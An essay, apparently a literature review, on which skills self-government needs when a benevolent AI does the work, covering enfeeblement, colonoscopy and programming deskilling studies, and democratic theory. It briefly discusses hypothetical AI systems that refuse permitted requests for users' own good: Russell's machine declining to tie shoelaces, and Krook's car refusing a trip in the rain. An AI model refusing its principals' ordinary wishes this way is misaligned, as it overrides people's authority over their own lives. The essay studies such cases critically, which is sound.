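# Which human competences self-government needs, and which skills can safely be lost to AI

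## The question: losing skills under an AI that means well

Deskilling is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool or another party now does the work. It has happened for as long as people have had tools, mostly without complaint. Calculators, for example, have replaced long division by hand almost everywhere outside the classroom. But suppose a ministry pays a disability benefit, and software applies the eligibility rule to every claim without error. The payments keep arriving on time, but officials gradually retire, and eventually nobody left in the ministry can explain why the rule counts some kinds of income and ignores others.

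The ministry's loss looks worse than the loss of long division, for reasons that have little to do with how hard the skill is. A quotient doesn't depend on anybody's decision, so someone who doubts the calculator can try another one or relearn the method from a schoolbook. But a benefit rule is a choice that some people made on behalf of others and could have made differently. A claimant who thinks the rule is unfair has to hear the reason for it before she can challenge that reason, and a minister who wants to change it has to know what the odd clause was there to protect. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, starts from a similar case, in which an agency sends an applicant a correct decision but no one the applicant can reach can explain why the rule takes the form it does.

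An obvious reply is that good enough software could explain the rule's purpose to anyone who asked. Perhaps that solves the problem entirely. But perhaps somebody still has to be able to judge the answer and decide otherwise, in which case the ministry has lost something that a better explanation will not restore. Much of the disagreement over AI and self-government is about which of these is right, and for which skills.

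### Terms

Some writers use "deskilling" more narrowly. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses it only for the atrophy of a skill that the learner once had. The wider sense, which includes never learning a skill, matters more for a whole society, because a skill can disappear in forty years if the young never learn it, even if everyone who has it keeps it.

Competence here means what a person, institution or public can reliably do, as distinct from what it has a formal right to do. The ministry in the example keeps every legal power to amend its rule, but it can no longer do so knowing what the amendment will undo. Self-government means that a people sets its own common aims and can question, correct and replace whoever or whatever carries them out. The people need not carry out those aims themselves, and in any large state they mostly do not, though theorists differ widely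 on how much democracy requires of ordinary citizens. So the fact that machines do the work does not by itself show whether a people still governs itself.

Benevolent AI, finally, is AI assumed to be highly capable and to act for people's good.

### Why grant that the AI is good

Present systems do not meet that assumption. Yao lists bias, opacity, invented facts and decisions that are hard to contest among their failings. Joshua Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, mentions cases in which news media blamed chatbots for users' self-harm. Anyone deciding today which skills a hospital or ministry can safely lose should take this into account.

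We assume that the AI means well to find out whether people would still have a reason to stay skilled once it can do the work. The obvious reasons are that the AI might make mistakes or turn on us. Both are good reasons, but they weaken as the technology improves. Yao makes this point about education: if learning matters only because current systems hallucinate or discriminate, then it matters less when the systems get better. Likewise, if citizens need their competences only in case the AI betrays them, they would no longer need them once engineers had made betrayal impossible.

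If people would need a competence even under a benevolent AI, they certainly need it under the flawed systems they have. But a skill they could safely lose if AI were reliable may still be badly needed while it isn't.

Writers also differ in how much capability and authority they grant the AI, which affects what they can prove. Yao's "perfect AI" executes any task flawlessly once somebody has set the goal, but he stipulates that it has no authority to decide which purposes should govern or who must answer for the result. He calls that boundary the hinge of his argument. If the AI may not set ends, it follows almost immediately that people must remain able to. Krook grants far more. He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that outperforms people across the board and acts in humanity's best interests while taking over decisions of every kind. It is harder to show that anything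 has gone wrong in that setting, so an argument that succeeded there would be stronger.

### Russell's cruise ship

The best-known version of this worry comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He named it enfeeblement, meaning that humanity loses the knowledge needed to run its own civilisation as machines take over the work. Most of his book *Human Compatible* (2019) is about how to avoid building machines that pursue the wrong objective and can't be stopped. He proposes a machine that is uncertain what people want, learns it from their behaviour, asks permission and lets them switch it off. Enfeeblement appears in the last chapter, where Russell supposes that this has worked and asks what could still go wrong.

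Russell starts from a rough estimate that more than a hundred billion people have lived and that together they have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or about ten years each. This was necessary because, until now, a civilisation could continue only if each generation taught the next what it knew. Knowledge stored on paper is of no use until somebody reads it. Machines can both store knowledge and act on it, so the practical reason to pass it on could disappear for the first time. Russell thinks that once it does, the process will be very hard to reverse, and people will become passengers on an endless cruise run by machines.

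Russell pairs this image with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people depend on a Machine that provides everything, understand it less and less, and end up reciting rituals over it as it breaks down. The two pictures describe different problems, though they are usually treated as one. A small corps of trained engineers might have saved everyone in Forster's story. On Russell's ship nothing breaks, and whatever is wrong with the passengers' position would still be wrong if nothing ever did, so only the cruise ship really tests the benevolence assumption.

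Russell half accepts the objection that a machine serving people's interests would foresee this loss of skills and refuse to contribute to it. Well-designed machines, he says, may understand that people value their autonomy and may insist that they keep it. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he imagines such a machine declining to tie someone's shoelaces, as a parent does when the child is old enough. But people may overrule the machine. The deference that makes Russell's machines safe seems to count against him here, since they will presumably also defer when users tell them to stop nagging and tie the laces.

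Russell thinks people would overrule the AI, despite how much they stand to lose, because of a tragedy of the commons, in which each person's sensible choice adds up to a result nobody wants. Someone who spent a decade becoming a structural engineer used to earn a living from it, and the public got a person who could tell whether a bridge was sound. When machines can assess the bridge, that living disappears. Hardly anyone will choose ten years of hard study when all that remains is a small contribution to humanity's control over its own affairs, with the benefit shared among billions.

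This argument is more persuasive about incentives than about how far skills would decay. In the interview, Russell says that grades, accolades and Nobel prizes exist mostly because competence has been useful, and that this system might fall apart quickly once competence is no longer useful. That is a conjecture, and chess is some evidence against it. A machine beat the world champion in 1997, and people still study the game for no practical reason. But chess players choose the game because they enjoy it, and the skills people keep up for pleasure may not include the ones a public needs, such as understanding benefit regulations, which few people are likely to study for fun.

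Russell's remedy is cultural and, he says, not technical. He wants a movement to shift people's ideals away from dependency and towards autonomy, agency and ability, which he compares to a modern version of Sparta's military ethos. He admits that this would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale, and that people might need superintelligent machines to help them do it. Both admissions are uncomfortable, because eleven pages earlier he advised extreme caution about engineering preferences on that scale, and asking machines for help in depending on them less is a poor start. His sketch is about a page long and does not mention that governments already pay people to hold skills that the market does not reward. Such payments can fix commons problems, but whether they would fix this one depends on whether a few skilled people are enough. Russell does not discuss that question or say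 which abilities people should train.

### What later writers made of it

The idea spread quickly through writing on AI risk, usually in a paragraph or two. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) includes "human enfeeblement" in a classification of risks and adds a concern missing from Russell's version, that weakened people and institutions would inherit dangerous technologies from earlier generations and mismanage them. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika tie the idea to politics. They describe know-how eroding as people delegate more and more important functions, until humanity "loses the ability to self-govern". They present this as a speculative hazard and do not say which know-how self-government depends on.

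Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, trace the decline to competition between firms, whereas Russell traces it to individuals who see no point in studying. Firms must replace workers with AI or lose out to competitors that do. As affairs speed up and grow more complicated, the only workable response to problems that AI has compounded may be to rely on AI still more. A change of ideals might therefore reach a student deciding what to learn, but it will do little for a company whose rivals have cut their costs in half. The idea had become standard enough for *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of risks drawn from many earlier lists, to mention people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" under lost agency and autonomy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that people who hand over enough decisions may also lose the ability to notice when a recommendation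 is bad, which would make the decline harder to halt.

None of these works measures any loss of skill. They describe a mechanism, and their conclusions are inferences from it. Most of the trials that might confirm or contradict those conclusions are more recent.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) gives the idea its fullest treatment under the assumption that the machine is benevolent. Krook argues that as AGI becomes better than people at making decisions, it becomes irrational for them to decide for themselves. Institutions adapt to the machine's speed and start to resist human decisions. People who stop making decisions lose the ability to make them. They then face a catch-22, because they fare worse if they assert themselves and better if they submit.

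Krook thinks submission is still a catastrophe, and compares it to the "happy slave" and to conservatorship. Defenders of American slavery claimed that the enslaved were content, but almost everyone now sees that contentment could not justify slavery. In a conservatorship, a court hands a person's decisions to a guardian for that person's own good. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, with her father controlling her money, work and daily schedule. Krook suggests that an AGI would put the whole human race in her position.

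The comparisons show that good treatment does not make up for being under someone else's power, but they are weaker evidence about skills. Krook notes that Spears still went on global tours after the conservatorship began, so she had plenty of competence when the court removed her right to run her own affairs. An enfeebled public, by contrast, would keep its votes, its parliament and its legal right to switch the machines off, but would lack the ability to use them well. Krook also assumes from the start that no reward can compensate for a loss of autonomy, which is what a contented passenger on Russell's ship would dispute.

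Krook fairly cites evidence for the other side, including insurance data showing that Waymo's driverless cars generate 88 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. If machines drive that much better, the case for letting people forget how to drive is strong. Krook responds by imagining a car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because of the rain. But he is objecting there to the car's authority to refuse, and an owner whose car obeyed every instruction would be just as unable to drive. He writes that "it is unclear where the line should be drawn" in extending the example to medicine, flying or law. His paper discusses dinner, dating, driving and voting without separating them, so even a reader who shares all his fears will not learn from it which of them to keep doing unaided.

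Others have tried to be more selective about which losses matter. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) argues that Russell focused on the wrong loss. He thinks people stand to lose, above all, the capacity to care about things, which he breaks down into skills such as putting a vague concern into words and making and keeping promises to one another. The position paper *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) is less worried. It argues that writing, arithmetic and automation all moved mental work out of people's heads, and that such supports have always been part of human intelligence. On this view, deskilling is not dangerous in itself, but becomes so when AI takes over evaluation and judgment and nobody rearranges human roles around it.

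### Three questions that get run together

These writers talk past one another partly because "will people lose the skills they need?" contains several questions, and an answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to another.

One question is which competences matter. In the ministry, losing the ability to work out each claimant's payment by hand probably does no harm, but losing the knowledge of what the rule is for probably does. Both abilities were found in the same office, and often in the same people, and those who lament lost knowledge in general terms do not distinguish between them.

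Another question is who must hold these skills. Yao is surely right that no society can require, or has ever required, everyone to master every technical operation they depend on. But he adds that a community may keep a few experts and still leave most of the people affected with no practical way to get reasons or remedies. He argues that those affected need a way to get reasons and help, that caseworkers, lawyers and officials need enough independent judgement to avoid becoming rubber stamps, and that the wider public needs places to argue about standards. It may be enough that somebody still knows how to do long division, but with the benefit rule it depends on who that person is and whether a claimant can get an answer from them.

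The loss of a competence can be hard to notice. *AI as Teammate* treats the atrophy of an existing skill as comparatively easy to spot, because assessments that used to show competence begin to show decline. A generation that never learned the skill has no earlier scores to compare against. The loss is also hard to see in the work itself because, as Yao observes, the first signs tend to look like improvements, such as cleaner essays, fuller hospital records and faster decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* proposes that societies agree on measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skill, and watch them for any widespread drop. Those measures would detect a general decline in these abilities but miss the problem at the ministry, whose officials might do well on all five and still not know why their rule ignores some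 kinds of income.

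## How skills fade when AI does the work

Three things could leave the ministry with nobody able to explain its income rule. Officials who once knew the reason for it may forget after years of letting the software answer every question. Officials who joined later may never learn it. Or the ministry may stop taking on trainees because the payments go out correctly without them, until the last person who understood the rule retires. Claimants would get no explanation in any of these cases, but some of the losses are much easier to repair than others, and researchers have studied them very unevenly.

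### Forgetting through disuse

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, is the source of the argument that people lose a skill when a machine does the work and they only watch. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and airliners. Their designers saw human operators as unreliable, so they automated as much of the operators' work as they could. The operators were left with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, mostly watching the system and taking over when it failed.

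An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that watching it does not maintain. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots the target and swings back and forth around it. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a novice again, and will discover this when the plant is already malfunctioning and needs a better operator than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons without practice are a poor substitute.

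Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers can make them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A company also installs automatic control because it works better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working well. The operator cannot follow the computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge in a more general way whether they are acceptable. Bainbridge thinks that if the computer took over because human judgement wasn't good enough, this task is impossible.

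If the machine never failed, it wouldn't matter that its operators were out of practice. But people would still have to judge what is acceptable, and officials at the ministry used to develop a sense of whether a rule was good by handling claims.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. Employers who bought such a system to save money may be reluctant to pay for that training.

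*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher at the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki, of a group of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. One group doesn't show how common such forgetting is, but there is similar evidence from pilots. Research cited in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) found that in automated cockpits, the flying skills pilots seldom practised got worse, especially mental ones such as navigation and remembering procedures.

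### The colonoscopy dispute

The best-known evidence that AI causes this kind of forgetting comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate goes with better cancer prevention. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

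*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 and then used it on only some days. It compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

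The clinics had changed in other ways, though. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many procedures in the second period as in the first. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists these and other published objections, and adds that the detection of advanced adenomas did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This would be easier to explain if the doctors had become a little less thorough, since they might then miss small growths but still catch the big ones.

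Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors may have become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the software was off. They also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to shift much in a few months, in order to rule out the possibility that the doctors had changed over time. If that is right, the doctors are also unlikely to have forgotten in a few months what an adenoma looks like.

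Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial that had a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covered 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had the software, while they used it and after they gave it up. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, the threshold Norway's registry uses, in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent with AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards, so the software made no clear difference to them. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI and then to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after giving up the software was no better or worse than their rate before they had it.

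Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. That is plausible, but the results for beginners don't rule out deskilling. Beginners usually improve with practice, and about 17 months passed on average between the trial's first phase and its last. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as making worse decisions after an algorithm's help is removed than one would have made without ever having it. By that definition, a beginner whose performance stayed the same for 17 months might have been deskilled. The trial can't show whether this happened, because it had no group of beginners who never used the software.

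A Japanese study makes the Polish result look less general. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years, with the software in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 colonoscopies on matched patients. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. The centre used AI alongside unaided work throughout, as the Polish clinics did, so the result also counts against the idea that switching between the two causes a temporary slump. But the study excluded examinations by novices, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial, points out that the research team included developers of the software.

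Even if the Polish finding is right, patients may be better off with the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, but they doubt that the whole gain is real. In the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI and 22.4 per cent without it. A trial run in those months would have shown a gain of about three points, although the rate before the software arrived was 28.4 per cent. A similar drop in unaided detection could have inflated the gains in other trials. It probably does not explain them entirely, because the Norwegian beginners found more polyps with AI than they did either before or after. It is still unclear whether finding more polyps saves lives. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, no randomised trial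 has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

Lenharo presents the Polish study as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats it as the only direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills. Given the Norwegian and Japanese results, the study is not strong enough evidence to rely on so heavily. The accountants are a better example of disuse because they had more than ten years to forget.

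### Never learning it

*AI as Teammate* treats the decay of an existing skill as the simplest failure to fix, at least in principle, because the learner can resume the practice that AI displaced. People who never had the skill have no earlier practice to resume. There is also better evidence that AI can stop people from learning skills than that it makes them forget skills they have, partly because researchers can randomise beginners and test them the same day.

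Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran such a trial with 52 software engineers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete and correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The assistant did not clearly save time, as engineers averaged about 23 minutes with it and 25 without it.

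The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code is wrong. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. People also need to know how to debug to check code that an AI has written. So the engineers who used AI were in a worse position than the plant operators of 1983, who had learned their skills before they began to lose them.

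How people used the assistant seems to have mattered as much as whether they had it. The four engineers who handed everything over to it finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven others, who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors, took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, nearly as much as the group without AI. But these groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own methods, so perhaps those seven would have learned more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much anyone remembered later.

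GPT-4o is now an old model, and programmers increasingly use agents that write whole programs with little prompting. Shen and Tamkin expect people to lose more knowledge with such tools, because working out what to ask a chat assistant is a kind of practice. Their pilot studies suggest that it may become hard to find a comparison group that doesn't use AI. In the first pilot, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and after stricter warnings about a quarter still did.

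A larger study found a similar pattern in school mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) worked with nearly a thousand high-school students. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot that would give them answers, some with an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problem, and some without AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, the students who had used the chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without AI. The students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, but no better, despite their lead in practice.

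Careful design may therefore prevent the loss of skill, but designs that leave people better off are harder to find. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its participants received feedback that prompted them to reflect on how they were using the AI, and they later scored close to the group without AI on an unaided test. In a logic-puzzle experiment described in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. They may have been less skilled at puzzles to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

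A few researchers have followed learners for longer. Trattner summarises a 2026 working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that tracks 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework marks rose, their closed-book exam marks fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations. Because nobody assigned the students to use AI, the estimate comes from comparing students who started at different times, and it is reliable only if they would otherwise have progressed alike.

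Song Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. They practised on Codeforces, a website that does not enforce any limit on AI, and some went on to two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. One programmer may use AI to practise more effectively and another may use it to avoid practising, yet their work on the website can look identical. The results are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting the first kind of programmer and keeping out the second. If that is right, an employer who looks only at finished work may not know which kind it has hired.

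AI sometimes leaves people more skilled. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at one firm, where an assistant suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and the newer and less skilled ones gained most. When the assistant was down, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement. The less experienced had apparently begun to communicate more like the firm's best agents. Outages are weaker evidence of what people retain than a randomised test, but this large study of people doing their real jobs is evidence against the idea that taking help always makes people less skilled.

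Tsipursky suggests that the support agents learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and try again, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. That may be right, though nobody has tested it directly. Another difference is that a novice can see everything in a good reply to a customer and imitate it, while working code does not show the mistakes its author avoided. A correct benefit decision seems more like code, because an official could read a thousand of them and still not learn why the rule ignores some kinds of income.

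AI help sometimes seems to leave people's skills unchanged. Trattner mentions an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people made better decisions with AI and afterwards were neither better nor worse at making them without it. The effect on learning evidently varies with the task and the tool, so a result from a mathematics class may not hold in a government office.

### Nobody left to teach

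An institution can also lose a skill by not replacing the people who have it. Junior lawyers used to learn the law partly by checking contracts, and junior accountants learned accounting by reconciling accounts. Their employers wanted the work done, and trained successors almost as a by-product. If AI now checks the contracts, the employer still gets them checked but no longer trains successors this way. Its results can stay the same while the senior lawyers remain, but by the time they leave there may be nobody who can teach the job.

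Bainbridge described this risk in 1983. The people who monitored automated plants then had once run plants by hand, and she reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. The early years of automation may therefore look safer than the later ones, even if the machines don't change. This is a reason to be careful with reassuring results about experienced doctors, who all learned to find adenomas before the software existed.

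There is little evidence that institutions are already losing skills in this way. Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well if they lack hands-on experience, and that the same goes for accounting and law, but this is an expectation, not a finding. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, comes closer to showing the change as it happens. In 12 of 13 interviews, developers said they now asked AI how to write something instead of asking senior colleagues. Most said they learned less deeply this way. One expected to "never be as good at programming as someone who grew up without artificial intelligence".

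In the same interviews, though, juniors still took questions about project conventions, business rules and the overall design of a system to their seniors. These questions are much closer to asking what the income rule is for than to calculating a payment. If AI took over only the questions about how to do things, seniors might have more time to explain why. But people may need to struggle with the routine work before such explanations mean much to them, as Bainbridge would expect, and we can't tell from the interviews whether they do.

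A benevolent AI might also do the teaching itself. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, the guided tutor did not worsen students' later performance without it, and a better tutor might improve that performance. An institution that had lost all its experts could then train new ones. But Russell's problem of motivation would remain, because the students had an exam to prepare for, while a ministry has no obvious reason to test its staff when all its payments are correct.

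### Civic skills

The people in these studies were looking for polyps, writing code, doing mathematics or answering customers. Most of the experiments tested them within minutes or months. The accountants had relied on their system for over a decade, but the tasks they had forgotten were part of their job. None of the studies tests whether an official can explain a rule after years of letting software apply it, whether a citizen can contest a decision, or whether a council can reach an agreement without AI.

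The closest research is on judging whether news claims are true, which voters have to do. Trattner reports a study by Rani and colleagues in which people discussed claims with an AI over four weeks. They judged claims better with its help. But their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from one session to the next, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined over the weeks. The study had no group that went without AI for the four weeks, so boredom or harder claims might have caused the decline.

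Technical AI researchers have barely looked at deskilling of any kind. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They found ten on threats to cognitive and mental health, and none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and much of the relevant work appears in medical and education journals. Still, the lack of evidence about civic skills may reflect what researchers have studied more than whether those skills are safe.

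Testing citizens would also be harder than testing engineers on a new library, since many citizens have never challenged an official decision or helped to run a public body, and so have no skill at these tasks to lose. How much citizens could lose to AI depends on which skills self-government requires of them.

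## What self-government asks of people

Democratic theorists disagree about how much citizens have to understand. Some think citizens only need to choose what the state should aim at. Others think a people governs itself only if its members take part in governing. The less a theory requires of citizens, the more they can safely leave to AI, so the least demanding theory needs the closest examination.

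### Choosing the aims

Thomas Christiano gives the least demanding answer in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019). Citizens choose society's aims, and legislators, officials and experts find the means. The aims include rights, outcomes and trade-offs, such as how much economic growth to give up for cleaner rivers, and they have to be definite enough to guide policy. Citizens don't have to draw up these aims themselves. They mostly choose between packages that parties and civic groups have prepared, as *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković 2015) explains.

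Christiano leaves aims to citizens and means to experts because people generally accept that there are experts on means but not on aims. An economist knows more than most of us about what a tariff will do, but a diverse public would not agree on who knows best what a society should want. So citizens need to know what they value and how to weigh one value against another, and they can leave questions such as the effects of a tariff to economists.

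Christiano himself calls the model in which citizens only choose their society's aims incomplete. If choosing aims were all they had to do, AI could take over almost all the rest of government. But citizens also need reasonable confidence that their society is pursuing those aims, because otherwise they have little control over it. They also need this confidence to revise their aims once they see what a policy has achieved and what it is like to live with. To have it, they must know some facts about what the government is doing.

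In *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), Jason Brennan argues that this need for facts ruins the scheme. He compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who can't sail and tells the captain to go to Bermuda. The owner can at least see on arrival whether the yacht is in Bermuda or Haiti, but voters often can't tell even that much. Suppose they elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles in four years. The party may have failed, or it may have done better than anyone else could have in a terrible slump. To find out, voters would need either the social science that Christiano said they could do without or the ability to tell which experts to believe. Brennan thinks voters who were good at picking experts would hardly need Christiano's scheme.

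Brennan also doubts that voters are competent to choose values. He says that bias and partisanship distort moral judgements as well as factual ones, and that many university students can't grasp the basics of political philosophy even when their grades depend on it. The point about students is weak, since people can know what they care about and still fail a philosophy exam. Ivanković mentions a more serious difficulty, that people can be wrong about what their own values imply. His example is a Muslim patient who refuses an intravenous drip because he thinks it would break his fast, although his religion allows it. People may also choose differently when the same options are worded differently, so whoever words the options has some influence over what the public appears to want. That includes a well-meaning AI, which would still have to choose some wording.

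Brennan's best point is that people can't choose aims sensibly without knowing what they would have to give up to achieve them. The ministry's benefit rule is an example. Nearly everyone wants disabled people to have enough to live on, and also wants claimants who can work a little to gain by doing so. With a fixed budget these aims conflict, because each pound of wages that the rule exempts leaves less for people who can't work at all. A voter who doesn't know about this conflict hasn't chosen between the two aims, even if she sincerely supports both.

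Voters need to understand how a policy would affect the things they care about, but this doesn't require knowing how the ministry works. Similarly, a patient can choose between two treatments after hearing the likely effects of each, without knowing any pharmacology. A good AI might explain a policy's effects better than any party does now, and so make Christiano's division of labour more workable. But voters would still need some reason to believe the explanation.

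### Keeping the experts answerable

Christiano has an answer to the question of why voters should believe experts. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, sets out four conditions from his earlier work that are meant to keep experts honest with people who can't follow their reasoning:

- **Solidarity:** citizens can trust experts who share their aims and background, as a union member might trust the union's economist.
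- **Overlapping understanding:** an economist can explain a theory to a policy analyst, who can explain most of it to a politician or a journalist, who can explain some of it to everyone else.
- **Competition:** experts who support rival parties look for evidence that their opponents have ignored.
- **Sanctions:** experts who are incompetent or dishonest lose their reputations and their jobs.

These conditions partly answer Brennan. No voter has to work out alone whether the Full Employment Party failed, because rival economists will argue about it in public and journalists will report the argument. But Prijić-Samaržija worries that citizens might still be trusting experts blindly, since the conditions could all hold without anyone outside the system knowing. She wants citizens to have their own evidence that the experts' procedures are reliable, even if they can't judge the experts' conclusions.

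All four conditions depend on people between the expert and the voter. If AI replaced both the economist and the analyst, the politician would have nobody to ask who understood more than she did and could explain it from their own knowledge. Sanctions would also change. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that firing an official has no equivalent when the official isn't a person. Competition might survive best, because rival AI systems could criticise one another. But that would help only if they didn't share blind spots, and somebody would still have to decide which to believe when they disagreed.

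So Christiano's theory allows much less deskilling than it first appears to. Most citizens could do without almost all technical knowledge, and most never had it. But a society would still need analysts, journalists and union economists who understood the subject well enough to tell when an expert was wrong or misleading, and AI is likely to take over their work.

### Were voters ever competent?

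A sceptic may say that AI can't take away a competence that voters never had. Christiano reports that in surveys over about sixty years, between 30 and 60 per cent of Americans got basic questions about politics wrong. Brennan and others conclude that most voters don't know enough to vote well.

Christiano accepts the figures but not the conclusion. He says people answer just as badly when researchers ask what is in their food or how their machines and tax laws work, yet they manage because they rely on others who know. Democracies also do rather well for their citizens, which suggests that citizens can pursue their own interests. Democracies protect human rights better than other governments do, and they tend to avoid famines and wars with other democracies. When a group gains the vote, its interests usually fare better. Christiano cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that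 the Voting Rights Act of 1965 greatly improved the economic fortunes of Black people and poor whites in the American South.

This is good evidence that people can use a vote without passing a quiz on politics, but it doesn't show that political knowledge is unimportant. Christiano also notes that richer and better-educated people know more about politics, and that politicians respond to them more. Wealth alone might explain some of that responsiveness, but if mainly poor people lost political knowledge, they could still lose influence.

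The sceptic is right that we can't measure a loss against an ideal citizen who never existed. A better baseline is what a society's voters, parties, press and courts could together notice and correct before they relied on AI. We could then test whether they can still do it with the AI switched off. Voters' quiz scores are a bad baseline because they can miss the loss. Suppose AI replaced most of the reporters and analysts on whom badly informed voters rely. The voters might score the same as before, even though they had lost the people who kept their ignorance from doing much harm.

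*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind for a single person. It compares what someone achieves after dealing with an AI adviser with what they could have achieved without one, judged by the goals they had at the outset. The paper acknowledges that this baseline stays fixed even though people's unassisted abilities fade with disuse. Updating it every year would be worse, since each year's small decline would become the new normal. But if we never update it, we will keep counting the loss of skills that nobody needs any more, such as using a slide rule. So anyone who claims a loss should name a task that self-government still involves and say who could do it before.

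### Being able to object

In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, says he thinks citizens need to be able to challenge particular decisions as well as choose aims. Elections help a public get policies it wants, but they don't stop a majority or a few well-placed insiders from getting policies that serve only themselves. Pettit compares citizens to newspaper editors because they can send back the laws their representatives write.

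Pettit thinks citizens can control a government in the same three ways that editors control what a newspaper prints. They can step in and change a decision, and they can make officials careful, because officials expect complaints. They also have what he calls virtual control over decisions they leave alone, since they could have objected and didn't.

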